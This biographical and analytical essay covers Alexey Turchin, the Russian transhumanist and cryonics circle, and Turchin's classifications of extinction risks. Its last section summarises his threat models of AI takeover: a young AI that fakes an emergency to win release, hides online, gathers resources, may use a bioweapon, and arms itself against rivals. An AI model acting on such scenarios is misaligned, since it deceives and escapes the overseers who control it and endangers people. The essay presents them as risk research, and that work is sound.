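# Alexey Turchin and Russian-language work on global catastrophic risk

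## The Russian transhumanist circle and Turchin's place in it

Alexey Turchin (born 1973) is an independent researcher from Moscow who writes about human extinction and how individuals might avoid death, subjects that most authors treat separately. He came to both through a small group of Russian activists who, from about 2003, held seminars, translated foreign books and began to freeze the dead. His 2008 book on human extinction was one of the first on the subject in Russian.

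An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. Cryonics means storing a dead person's body or brain at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. People can be interested in one of these without the others, but the interests overlapped before the Russian circle formed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

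### The movement and its cryonics company

Turchin credits four people with organising the Russian Transhumanist Movement around 2003: Danila Medvedev, Valeria Pride, Igor Artyukhov and Igor Kiriluk. Medvedev was a financial analyst with a doctorate in the subject, and Artyukhov was a biophysicist. Kiriluk (1974–2022) translated David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use technology to abolish suffering. Around 2013 he also helped to organise Moscow's first meeting on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The founding date is a little uncertain. Черемных and Губанов (2024), in *Трансгуманизм как общественное движение* ("Transhumanism as a social movement"), also give 2003 and trace the group to the Russian Philosophical Society, but the Lifeboat Foundation's promotional biography, *Dr. Danila Medvedev*, gives 2004.

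Medvedev started as a translator. In 2002 he put a Russian version of the Transhumanism FAQ online, when a search for the Russian word for "transhumanism" reportedly gave three results, all irrelevant. A year later he published the first Russian translation of *The Prospect of Immortality*, the book with which the American Robert Ettinger launched cryonics in the 1960s.

The movement's main theme was immortality, but its programme also addressed extinction. In the mission statement that Черемных and Губанов reproduce, the members warn that "supertechnologies" are developing so fast, and with so little control, that everyone must choose between doing nothing, in which case humanity perishes, and building a splendid future together, "including for ourselves".

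The company KrioRus grew out of this group, but accounts differ on when it began. Artyukhov had been storing the brain of Russia's first cryonics patient since 2003. Lifeboat Foundation dates the company to May 2005. In ForkLog's *Inside Russia's cryonics industry* (2026), Pride, who now runs KrioRus, dates it to 2006. She recalls a seminar that year where the participants realised that they wanted to be frozen too and that American services were too expensive and too far away. Eight of them found a storage vessel, rented a small space and registered a company. The two dates are mostly compatible if the project started in 2005 and the business in 2006. KrioRus accepted its first client in 2005, before it had any storage, and her relatives had to keep her brain in dry ice.

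Pride says the procedure takes about two weeks. Staff cool the body with ice while surgeons spend four to fourteen hours replacing the blood with solutions that set as a solid gel instead of forming crystals that would tear the cells, as water does. Staff then cool the body to −196 °C over ten days. Up to ten patients are stored head down in one vessel of liquid nitrogen, so that the brain stays cold longest if the level drops. Preserving a whole body costs about 3.8 million roubles, and preserving only the brain costs 1.8 million.

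Nobody has revived a cryopreserved person. In an interview summarised in *Россия — вторая в мире по количеству криосохраненных тел после США* (Тюлюбаева, 2026), Artyukhov himself calls restoring the brain and preserving the personality the hardest part, and accepts that nerve cells may start to break down before death. The physician Alexander Karasev told a newspaper quoted in *Эксперт рассказал, возможно ли воскрешение замороженных людей в будущем* (Захарова, 2026) that even if doctors could restart the heart, they would find the nerve tissue irreversibly destroyed. Pride answers that researchers have already frozen a rat kidney reversibly, and that a person dying now cannot wait for the medicine of the next century. The kidney result is progress in preserving organs, but it doesn't address the problem of preserving the personality, because a kidney holds no memories.

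### Batin's organisations

Mikhail Batin (born 1972) came to the movement from regional politics. He had trained as a social worker and headed the social policy committee of the Kostroma regional parliament, but he came to think that ageing would undo whatever such work achieved. He recalls in the Lifespan.io interview *Mikhail Batin’s Crusade Against Aging* that in 2007 he set up a society that organised rallies and petitions for life extension and won some support from the regional government. The Science for Life Extension Foundation followed in 2008. Its stated mission was to support research into life-extension techniques. Medvedev was its vice-president until 2009, and Turchin joined in 2010 and later held the same title. The movement, the cryonics company and the foundation therefore drew on a very small pool of people.

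In 2020 Batin and Anastasia Egorova founded Open Longevity, a non-profit that combines research with campaigning. Its team built Open Genes, a database of genes linked to ageing, and paid a laboratory in Istanbul to test combinations of four genes in flies until the money ran out. Every month its volunteers go out in "Say Forever" T-shirts and ask strangers how long they want to live. Batin calls the organisation "a conscription service" in another interview, *Building Support for the War Against Aging*. He thinks political pressure has to come before the science, because researchers need funding to get the results that would attract funding. His model is Mary Lasker, who campaigned for American spending on cancer research.

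### Turchin between two sets of readers

Turchin studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Alexei Valerievich Turchin*. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin* dates his activity in the Russian movement from 2007, and the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin* dates his work at Batin's foundation from 2010. These short notices from sympathetic organisations are adequate sources for dates but don't help in judging his standing.

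Early on, Turchin translated English-language literature on extinction into Russian. The Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with such risks, put him in charge of all the Russian translations on its site. He translated Bostrom's paper on existential risks, which had defined the term, and his primer on the doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity has left from how many people have lived so far. He also translated a paper by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark on how unlikely a doomsday catastrophe is, and two essays by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one on AI as a factor in global risk and one on the biases that distort people's judgement of catastrophes. These translations let Russian readers who knew no English follow much of the young field before Turchin's own book came out.

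Bostrom wrote a short foreword for that book on extinction by Turchin. His Oxford institute's publication list gives the foreword as Bostrom (2008), in *Parenthetical word*, evidently an over-literal translation of the Russian for "introductory remarks". The book appeared in the series *Dialogues about the Future*, with Pride, a founder of KrioRus, as one of the editors. The same series included a transhumanist collection, Прайд и Коротаев (2008), in *Новые технологии и продолжение эволюции человека?* ("New technologies and the continuation of human evolution?").

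From 2019 to 2021 he published a "Russian x-risks newsletter" in English for online forums where people discuss such risks. He gave his reasons in the first issue. Russia, he wrote, combines high technological capability with poor management, a high tolerance of risk and a wish to catch up militarily with the West and China, and its rate of air disasters and car accidents is ten times that of developed countries. He added that most work on preventing global catastrophes is done in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and that the best policies there may not help if the catastrophe starts somewhere else.

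The last of these points is the strongest, and it would hold for any nuclear power outside the West. The tenfold figure has no source, and it measures road and airline safety, so it applies to laboratories and missile ranges only if they are managed in the same way. Some of the news Turchin collected suggests they are. In September 2019 a gas tank exploded during renovation at Vector, the virology centre near Novosibirsk that is one of two places in the world to hold live smallpox. Nothing leaked, but Turchin thought the explosion pointed to a type of accident that nobody had predicted, a "multipandemic" in which many deadly agents escape at once, and he suggested keeping them in separate places. But when CNN linked a nuclear accident at Severodvinsk that August to a Russian doomsday weapon, he objected that the nuclear-powered cruise missile probably involved could carry only an ordinary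 nuclear warhead.

One reader of Turchin's newsletter told him that its items on Putin and wind turbines and on the death of an astronomer had little to do with existential risk. Another asked whether he wrote it mainly for Russians. He replied that most of his Russian friends read English and had probably seen the news already.

### Bernstein's fieldwork

The fullest outside account of the circle is *The Future of Immortality*, by the Harvard anthropologist Bernstein (2019). She first went to meet KrioRus in the summer of 2013 and did a year and a half of fieldwork with the transhumanists. In *Anya Bernstein*, an interview for the magazine *Sreda*, she told Eugene Kuchinov that she arrived with a hypothesis from the American literature that cryonics is a libertarian practice which borrows its language from investment and insurance. It fitted Moscow badly, since people there froze their relatives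 first, and even their pets, and told her that preservation should be a state programme open to everybody, like medical insurance. They said they ran a company only because conditions left them no choice.

The cryonicists also advised her to study the Fedorovians, followers of Nikolai Fedorov, the nineteenth-century librarian who wanted humanity to unite and resurrect all its dead. The two groups disagreed over religion. The Fedorovians see resurrection as a Christian task that must include everyone at the same time. Svetlana Semenova, a historian of philosophy who edited Fedorov's works, refused cryonics for herself because she did not want to come back with only a chosen few. The transhumanists are mostly atheists, Medvedev emphatically so. Bernstein found that the two groups quarrelled and sometimes denounced each other, but depended on each other because they had no one else to talk to.

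The transhumanists also quarrelled with Pavel Luksha and Timur Shchukin, the founders of a group called NeuroNet, over what has to survive. Luksha and Shchukin imagined a collective consciousness in which minds could merge, and cared about the survival of humanity as a whole. The transhumanists rejected this. For them, immortality meant that one particular person goes on existing, which struck Bernstein as a very Christian attitude for atheists. They agreed much less about what form this person should take, and some hoped to leave the body behind and travel the universe as rays of light.

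When Bernstein first argued with Batin, he held that the movement needed only biology and that the social sciences and humanities were superfluous. Four years later he was defining transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation, in language she recognised as Fedorov's. His own interviews support her reading. In *Building Support for the War Against Aging*, he credits Fedorov with the idea that ordinary people can achieve anything if they unite. He kept his scientific standards, however. In the same interview he dismisses anti-ageing clinics as sellers of "essentially useless procedures" and asks for large clinical trials of common lifestyle advice. By 2017 he and Turchin, especially Turchin, were also arguing that immortality was unattainable under capitalism, a view Bernstein did not find among American transhumanists.

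### Extinction or ageing

Batin joined Turchin in pairing the two subjects when they co-wrote *Futurology: 21st Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe?*, but he campaigns only against ageing. Asked why in *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, given that he objects to death in general, he answers that ageing is the world's number one killer. Nuclear holocaust comes up in the earlier interview only as an exception to the claim that everybody will get some age-related illness. His position is coherent, because ageing is certain to kill while a global catastrophe is only possible. The transhumanists reasoned the same way when they told Bernstein that the chance that "we will all die" within a century, if nobody acts, is exactly one hundred per cent.

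Bernstein noticed, however, that the calculation is incomplete. The people she studied took it for granted that there would always be electricity, servers for their digitised minds and someone to pour in the liquid nitrogen. A frozen patient needs liquid nitrogen for decades or centuries, so anything that ends civilisation would also end the patient's chance of revival. On that reasoning, cryonicists have a personal stake in Turchin's subject, yet Bernstein heard little interest in it.

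Medvedev's interests fall somewhere between Batin's and Turchin's. He wants global governance with a transhumanist agenda, and he designed NeyroKod, software meant to help people plan projects over thirty to fifty years and deal with global problems. But his biography lists head transplants, life support and cryonics as the means of immortality, and it mentions no study of any particular extinction risk. He and Batin seem to have accepted that humanity could destroy itself and left the study of specific risks to Turchin.

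How much influence any of them had is disputed. The critic O. V. Polyakova, quoted by Черемных and Губанов, describes transhumanists as something like a hobby club or even a "commercial enterprise", whose ideas interest only the like-minded and will hardly affect society this century. Черемных and Губанов, who favour a moderate transhumanism, reply that the movement already has a noticeable effect on culture. They rely mostly on a survey of organisations and their programmes, which is better evidence that the groups are active than that they influence culture. Lifeboat Foundation says that Medvedev's media strategy made immortality an accepted topic in Russia and that thanks to him even Patriarch Kirill knows what transhumanism is. The patriarch called transhumanism dangerous and unacceptable in October 2022.

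### The circle in 2025 and 2026

KrioRus has kept growing. Pride counted 106 human patients in March 2026. In October, Artyukhov put the total for Russia at 109 out of 740 worldwide, second to 566 in the United States (РИА Новости, *Россия занимает второе место в мире по числу крионированных пациентов*, 2026). The founders had a public dispute, and Pride says she is now the sole owner. The company also holds Kiriluk's brain, and his friends talk to a language-model copy of him.

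Batin is in Los Angeles. He spoke against escalation on Russian television before the war in Ukraine began, and he broke with Russia over the war. He told Lifespan.io that he still believes in changing policy through elected politics, but "we just can't do it in today's Russia".

The Russian state has been putting more money into ageing research, but there is no sign that the circle is involved. The circle once had some ties to state institutions. Batin sat on the board of the Gerontological Society of the Russian Academy of Sciences and directed a centre at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, and KrioRus worked with a state research fund on the reversible freezing of organs. Pride told ForkLog that she plans to sustain KrioRus with private money, from a fund of real estate, shares and cryptocurrency and from patients' bequests. She is also counting on several thousand supporters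 who she believes would not let it close.

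## How Turchin catalogues the ways humanity could die out

Turchin's work on extinction consists mainly of gathering every way he can find for humanity to die out, sorting them by a few variables and trying to judge which matter most. He began in 2008 with two books in Russian. The main one was *Structure of the global catastrophe*, which the Moscow publisher URSS reissued in 2010, and the other was *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 Other Scenarios of the End of the World"). Turchin used "global catastrophe" to mean an event that kills all of humanity, although English-language authors often use the phrase for lesser disasters.

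### Causes, chains and errors

In *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* Turchin goes through the risks one cause at a time, asks how causes might combine and discusses the errors people make in judging them. Combinations matter because few disasters would kill everybody on their own. Turchin later explained this in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017), written with David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster. A disaster that leaves survivors may coincide with a second one, set it off, or leave people too weak to prepare for it. If civilisation collapses, the survivors may find that the easily mined fuels and ores are gone. A new endemic disease may stop them from living close together, and the next natural disaster can more easily wipe out a small population. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate, by judgement rather than from data,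 that a disaster with a billion deaths has at least a 1 per cent chance of leading to extinction, and that a collapse of civilisation has a 10 per cent chance.

Turchin's discussion of errors drew on the essay about biases that he had translated, in which Yudkowsky (2008) applies psychologists' experimental findings on systematic mistakes in reasoning to extinction. Yudkowsky also suggests that if the Earth is destroyed, "it will probably be by mistake". Another source of error is that no species survives its own extinction to observe it, so any species that looks back at its history will find that it never went extinct, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call this the "anthropic shadow".

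In Turchin's next book, *Futurology. XXI Century*, Batin and Turchin (2012) argue that rapid technological progress leads either to physical immortality or to global catastrophe, and that humanity may settle which one within this century. Their list of errors in judging risk also relies on Yudkowsky's essay. They wrote the book to make readers act, and they hold each person responsible for the outcome.

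As a forecast, the dilemma leaves out some possibilities. Progress could slow down, so that people go on ageing and nobody destroys the world. Humanity could also achieve immortality and then suffer a catastrophe. If the risk of extinction stayed at 50 per cent a century, a person who never aged would have about one chance in a thousand of living through ten centuries. This is a better argument than the dilemma for joining the two subjects, because a cure for ageing is worth much less in a world that stays dangerous.

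### The map of 2015

While writing the 2008 book, Turchin showed it to a geologist who was a family friend. They discussed a proposal to send scientific instruments to the Earth's core in a probe that would melt its way down. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had argued that such a probe might let gas escape from the core and kill all life on Earth. The geologist replied that his institute had designed a cheaper version but had no money to build it. Turchin advised against building it. The danger is speculative, but Turchin was surprised by how easily he had come across it. If a friend outside the field knew of a possible way to destroy humanity without quite recognising it as one, specialists elsewhere might know of many more.

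He responded with a list, which grew to about 100 items, "although not all of them are really dangerous". In 2015 he published it online as a map, his term for a one-page chart that sorts every known risk by a few variables. He had found that maps attracted more interest than plain text, and he planned to rearrange his book so each chapter opened with a map.

Turchin sorted the risks by how they would kill people and the historical epoch in which they could happen. He based the epochs on the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's model of the future, in which technology grows exponentially and produces "super technologies" around the middle of this century. He then graded each risk by probability as main, possible or hypothetical, and added estimates for 2030 and 2050.

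An asteroid impact and an engineered pandemic show how the sorting works. The asteroid's mechanism is a collision, which requires no technology, so it belongs with the natural risks present in every epoch. The pandemic's mechanism is disease, and its epoch starts only when genetic engineering becomes cheap and widespread, which on Kurzweil's curve happens before advanced nanotechnology or superintelligent AI. The pandemic would count as a main risk. The asteroid is harder to grade, because scientists understand impacts well but expect fatal ones to be extremely rare. Calling it "hypothetical" would suggest that the mechanism is in doubt, as it is with the probe. With only three grades, Turchin cannot separate a well-understood but rare event from one that may be physically impossible.

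Turchin compared the map to the periodic table and hoped it would help to predict new risks. Someone could keep the mechanism fixed and move through the epochs, from a natural pandemic to an engineered one and then to a "multipandemic" of many agents at once. This is a useful way to search for risks, but chemists could predict missing elements because chemical properties recur in a regular pattern. Nobody has found such a pattern in disasters, so an empty cell in Turchin's grid may not correspond to an undiscovered risk. The epochs also depend on Kurzweil being right about the pace of technology.

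Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability, and uses the first two to distinguish six types. His typology helps readers compare how bad outcomes would be, while Turchin's helps them find the causes and see when each becomes possible, which is more useful for prevention.

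Readers objected to what he had included. One said that the map mixed human extinction with the collapse of civilisation, since running out of resources, for example, could not kill everyone. It also contained things that merely sound bad, such as fascism, and left out voluntary extinction. Turchin replied that he meant to show only extinction risks, but that collapse and dangerous ideologies make extinction more likely. He promised to move them to a separate line at the bottom as "second level risks". This is a good answer and fits his view that disasters come in chains, but in giving it he conceded that some of the 100 items were not themselves ways for humanity to die out.

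### Where the numbers came from

Another reader admired the map's completeness and asked how Turchin had arrived at the probabilities for 2030 and 2050. He answered that probability means something different here, because extinction would happen only once and without observers. He called the figures "more or less arbitrary" and said he had chosen them to show that the risks were high and growing, with a total of around 50 percent, in line with other authors' estimates. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of 30 percent in 200 years and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of 50 percent in 100 years.

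These two estimates don't support the total. At a constant rate, 30 per cent in 200 years is about 16 per cent a century, a third of Rees's figure. Leslie's published estimate actually covered five centuries, which makes it about 7 per cent a century. Rees was estimating the chance that present civilisation would not survive the century, and civilisation can end without everybody dying. So Turchin fitted his numbers to a total based on one misremembered estimate and one estimate of collapse, which his critic had told him to keep separate from extinction. He deserves credit for being open about his method, but the percentages on the map reflect only his opinion that the danger is large and rising.

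### Colours in place of percentages

Turchin tried to do better in his paper with Denkenberger, which gives several reasons why a single probability is a poor way to communicate these risks. A one-off event has no frequency. There are hard data on asteroids and some on volcanoes, climate change and nuclear winter, but almost none on new technologies. The risks also affect one another, and some grow from year to year, so no fixed annual figure can describe them. An informal survey had put the chance of extinction this century at 19 per cent, a figure Turchin and Denkenberger consider meaninglessly precise.

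They propose six colours, modelled on the Torino scale that astronomers use for asteroids. Orange, yellow and green each cover a hundredfold range of probability over the next 100 years, and red covers a tenfold one. They argue that these wide ranges are good enough for decisions, because people would respond to a 5 per cent chance of an asteroid impact in nearly the same way as to a 25 per cent chance. They also assign each colour a level of response from a classification by the researchers Tonn and Steifel.

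| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Level of response | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | A world war about to begin |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and strict controls | Failure to control AI |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Eruption of a supervolcano |
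| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs |
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becoming a red giant |

Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction at about one in a million (0.0001 per cent) per century, which is in the middle of the green range.

Nuclear war is harder to rate. They cite an estimate of 0.02 to 7 per cent a year for an accidental war between the United States and Russia. Over a century that runs from 2 per cent to near certainty, and they settle on roughly 10 per cent for a war that ends in collapse. They also cite the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. On Oman's figures, the risk of extinction would be yellow at most, even if the war were certain to happen. It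 becomes orange only if a collapse of civilisation has about a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction, as they assumed earlier. Orange is defensible, because Oman may well have left out the later steps towards extinction, but it depends on a guess about how likely collapse is to lead there.

The scale gives even less guidance on AI. Turchin and Denkenberger say that experts could agree to call a risk red when its probability is unknown, and they use AI as their example. In a second chart, which adds the size of the disaster, they put AI that does not share human goals at 1 to 10 per cent, which would normally be orange. They seem to raise it to red because it could end all life on Earth. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it means a colour can stand for either a measured frequency or experts' worry, and members of the public who see only the colours cannot tell which.

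They also colour the total risk red, and expect that some kind of global catastrophe, meaning a disaster with at least a billion deaths, will "most likely" happen within 100 years. This is a lower threshold than Turchin set in his Russian books. A total of 50 per cent would be red, as would the survey's 19 per cent, but Leslie's 7 per cent would be orange. The scale therefore removes false precision but doesn't settle the disagreement between the estimates.

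When Turchin presented the scale online, a reader asked who would use it. The reader said that experts would find it too simple, and that in the United States the important conversations were more technical and took place inside the defence and emergency agencies. Turchin answered that he expected the United Nations to set up a committee on global risks one day, which would use the scale as other bodies use scales for hurricanes and volcanoes.

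### The danger of publishing a list

A catalogue of ways to kill everyone may itself be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Turchin knew this when he published the map, and he asked readers to tell him what was missing but to send dangerous ideas privately. If even mentioning an idea would raise the risk, they were to say only that it existed.

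Turchin had earlier offered prizes for improvements to a map of ways to prevent extinction, and they had worked well. He offered none for the map of risks, because prizes "may encourage people to be too creative in thinking about new risks". The distinction makes sense, since a useless idea for a shelter does little harm. But he had also designed the grid to help people predict new risks and planned a wiki page explaining each risk, and someone who wants to cause harm could use the grid too.

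Whether the list does more good than harm depends largely on who is likely to cause a catastrophe. If Yudkowsky is right that it would probably happen by mistake, warnings are valuable, and the geologist is the sort of person who needs them. If the main danger comes from people who want to kill, a list may help them choose a method. Turchin takes both dangers seriously. With Denkenberger he warns of "purposeful malignant agents" in nanotechnology and of terrorist states and amateur biologists in synthetic biology. A short label on a chart gives an attacker little practical help, so the map was probably safe to publish, but the wiki pages would have been a greater risk.

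In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Turchin complains that existing ideas for prevention lack structure, which makes it hard to choose between them or carry them out in the right order. He sorts them into a Plan A and a Plan B in case Plan A fails. His earlier map was arranged the same way, running from international cooperation and faster technological development to bunkers, remote islands and converted submarines, and then to a Plan C of leaving information about humanity behind. The argument for faster development is that humanity would get through the dangerous period sooner, but this is an awkward remedy because most of the risks he rates highest come from new technology.

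### Ways for a simulation to end

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) applies the same method to a far more speculative danger. Bostrom had argued that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, they have no interest in doing so, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. Turchin and colleagues add that the simulators need not be our descendants. In a large universe, aliens might simulate us too, for instance to estimate how often civilisations survive. We could then be in a simulation even if humanity dies out before it can run one.

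They sort possible simulations by purpose, size, computing power required, type of creator and several other variables. The purposes include testing AI for safety, scientific research, entertainment and bringing back the dead. The argument depends heavily on computing power. Simulating every atom in the observable universe might take more than 10⁸⁰ operations a second, while simulating a single human mind might take only 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰. Simulations that need less computing power should therefore be far more numerous, so if we are in one, it is probably small, short and built around a few observers.

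They then list ten ways a simulation could end, from most to least probable. The most probable is an overload of the computers that run it, which could happen when the people inside begin to run simulations of their own. Next, the simulation might stop once it has shown how the first advanced AI turns out, or it might have been made to study global catastrophes. Less probable causes include accumulated errors, the inhabitants' discovery that they are in a simulation, and a power cut in the outside world. The least probable is reaching some threshold that nobody inside knows about. They conclude that most of the likely types of simulation would end within tens to hundreds of years. The exception is a simulation made to resurrect the dead, whose creators would move everyone in it to another world.

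Turchin's colleague Medvedev had objected to this kind of reasoning in 2003, arguing that people in a simulation cannot draw conclusions about the world outside and so cannot use such conclusions to prove that they are in one. Turchin and colleagues reply with the example of a dream in which an apparently omniscient alien tells the dreamer "You are dreaming". The person is dreaming in either case, because the alien is telling the truth if it is real and is part of a dream if it is not.

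The reply works only if a real alien would be honest. Even then, it shows only that the person is dreaming and reveals nothing about the bedroom. Ranking the ten endings requires much more, because the order depends on how many resources computing takes in the outside world and on what the simulators want. Turchin and colleagues admit that both are uncertain. Every entry in the ranking is a guess about beings nobody has observed, whereas the 2015 map at least included the asteroid, whose measured frequency could be compared with the other risks.

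Discussing simulations could also be an information hazard, if the simulators shut down any world whose inhabitants discover they are simulated. Turchin and colleagues take some comfort from about 20 years of open discussion without a shutdown. They add that this is weak evidence because no one would survive a shutdown to observe it, just as no species can find its own extinction in its past.

### Readers in Russia and abroad

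In Russia, Turchin's work on risk was published on the margins of academia. Pride and the historian I. V. Sledzevsky co-edited the series that included *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*. Russian philosophers who write about catastrophe often start from social theory, such as Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk society" in which a state of emergency might become normal, so they have little need for a list of a hundred mechanisms.

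The nearest Russian counterpart to Turchin's forecasting is the work of Akop Nazaretyan (1948–2019), a Moscow psychologist who studied crises throughout human history. Nazaretyan argued that as a society's technology grows more powerful, it needs stronger cultural restraints on violence, and that societies that fail to develop them destroy themselves or their surroundings. He also relied on calculations in which the intervals between major turning points in evolution and history keep shrinking, towards a limit around the middle of this century.

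Turchin expects the worst danger at about the same time as Nazaretyan does, but he bases this on Kurzweil's curve and on particular technologies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both men extend an accelerating trend to the point where it can't continue. They differ more in what they would have people do. Nazaretyan's theory focuses on values and self-restraint, and it gives no way to distinguish one weapon from another. Turchin's grid can include dangers with no historical precedent, but not the slow cultural change that Nazaretyan thought had saved humanity before.

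English-language researchers accepted Turchin as a contributor. Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed Turchin's book among its publications. The final version of the colour scale, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), appeared in a special issue of the journal *Futures* that drew many of its papers from a 2016 conference on catastrophic risk at Cambridge. Publication doesn't mean that any government or agency adopted the scale.

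Turchin also co-wrote *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) with thirteen other researchers, including Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg. The names after Baum's are in alphabetical order, so Turchin's place near the end doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

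## What Turchin says about AI

The choice between physical immortality and global catastrophe that Batin and Turchin presented in 2012 depends largely on artificial intelligence. Turchin thinks that a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, could kill everyone, but that it also offers the best chance of controlling biotechnology and nanotechnology once thousands of people can misuse them. On this view, even a successful ban on AI would be dangerous because it would leave the other risks in place.

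Turchin took much of his framework from Yudkowsky, whose essay on AI he had translated. Yudkowsky described an AI that improves its own design, uses the gain to improve itself again, and surpasses every rival within days or weeks. He also supplied some of the standard examples of failure. An AI built to make people happy, and told to measure its success by counting smiles, might cover the universe with printed smiley faces. In 2004 he suggested that an AI should instead work out what people would ask for if they had more time and intelligence. Turchin accepts most of this, but he thinks catastrophes could also happen well before an AI becomes superintelligent, or long after it has taken over.

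### Three levels of power

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) uses two variables to sort several dozen ways AI could end civilisation or kill everyone. The first is the AI's power, which Turchin and Denkenberger expect to grow with time, so it indicates how long people have to prepare. The second is who or what causes the disaster, which shows where to aim prevention. The cause could be a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company that puts profit before safety, the AI itself, or several parties caught in a race.

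| Level | Stages | Typical catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Current systems; robots with some language | Viruses that attack infrastructure; engineered pandemics; drone swarms |
| Young AI | Early self-improvement; revolt; escape; hiding | AI causes a disaster in order to escape or to stop its rivals |
| Mature AI | Rule over the Earth; spread through the galaxy | AI pursues a harmful goal, fights another AI or stops working |

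Suppose a laboratory builds a program that finds flaws in software. At the narrow level, the program has no plans of its own, but a state or a criminal could put it into a virus that adapts to many kinds of hardware and shuts down power, transport and food production together. The laboratory then has the program help rewrite its own code until it slightly exceeds human ability. If it now turns against its makers, it still runs only on their computers, so it might start or fake an emergency to persuade them to release it.

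Once on the internet, the AI has to hide while it gathers resources. It has little time, because its makers can run a second copy to hunt for it and other teams are close to building their own. It may therefore use something crude, such as a simple bioweapon. If it wins, it can pursue whatever goal it has. Even then, a bug might stop it and every system that depends on it.

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single measure covers every level, because each stage of this path needs different protection. Better security at power stations would limit the virus but wouldn't hold back a superintelligence. Giving the AI good goals would matter a great deal after a takeover but wouldn't stop a criminal who uses an obedient program.

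Turchin and Denkenberger describe three of the dangers they list as new or neglected: bioterrorists who use narrow AI, a "young AI" partway through its development, and the late failure of an AI that everyone relies on. Young AI is the most original of these. They argue that because a young AI has little time and many enemies, a benevolent one would at first behave in almost the same way as one whose only goal is to make paperclips.

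Turchin and Denkenberger roughly estimate how long the first general AI would have before a rival appears. They assume that about 100 teams are trying to build one and will succeed at dates spread evenly over two years, which puts about seven days between one success and the next. With only five serious teams, the gap would be nearly five months, and the first AI would be under less pressure to act quickly. They add that a team that sees a rival succeed may launch its own system early, which would shorten the gap.

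The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published a simpler scheme in 2015. It sorts dangers by whether they enter before or after people start using a system, and by whether their cause is inside or outside the system. It is better for tracing a fault to its origin, while the 2018 classification is better for working out what a system of a given strength could do. However, the 2018 classification fits current AI badly. Language models know something about almost every subject, so they are not narrow, but they still depend on people to train and run them. They belong roughly in the row for human-level AI, which Turchin and Denkenberger left almost empty.

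Turchin later divided superintelligence into seven sizes. He placed the start of existential risk somewhere between an AI with the abilities of Google and one that does a century of humanity's work in a year. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that narrow AI could already cause extinction.

### Why an AI might arm itself

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger start from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's idea that very different AIs would tend to seek resources and protect themselves, because an AI can reach almost any goal more easily with more resources and can't reach it once switched off. They add that an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth will come into conflict with its owners, governments, other teams and other AIs, and will need some means of defeating them.

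The conflict remains even if the AI has good intentions. To protect everybody, it must be able to reach everybody, and if its success is uncertain, it may calculate that some deaths are worth the result. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with the Soviet Union, which promised to improve workers' lives and then spent a very large share of its resources on weapons.

They expect armies to have an advantage in building such an AI. An AI that rebels early must hide, which favours a small program, while improving itself, which favours a large one. An AI that cooperates with its owners avoids this problem, and owners who want power over the world have the most reason to help it. Turchin has since made the same argument about an AI that partners with a billionaire.

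The word "military" makes the conclusion sound stronger than it is. Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation as creating instruments that can kill an opponent or "change his will without negotiations", together with a strategy for winning. Hacking a rival's computer would count. The argument also applies only to AIs whose goals have no limit in space or time, because an AI that completes a task within a budget and then stops has no reason to conquer anyone.

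Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI without military aims will lose to one that has them. But this assumes that nobody can restrain the aggressor, and strong states often trade with weak neighbours because they gain more from trade than from war. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a mathematical model in which rational agents cooperate as long as this is true. They also list several peaceful alternatives, including an international ban and a balance between many AIs. If any of these can work, a military AI is a serious danger but not inevitable.

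They deal better with the objection that a superintelligent AI would foresee the damage and hold back. Scientists from the American atomic bomb project predicted the nuclear arms race in 1945, but that didn't stop it. Rivals who can't trust each other may arm even when they all know the danger.

Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that destroying civilisation would help a young AI only if it had its own source of energy and a safe place to run. Turchin has since written that present infrastructure is not automated enough to run without people, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity.

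### Making one AI safe, or all of them

If the danger comes from rivalry, making one AI safe is not enough. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) call a solution local if it makes a particular AI safe and global if it ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They sort global solutions into four groups. Three differ in how many AIs would exist: none, one that prevents all others, or many that police each other. In the fourth, people would become part of the AI or control it from inside.

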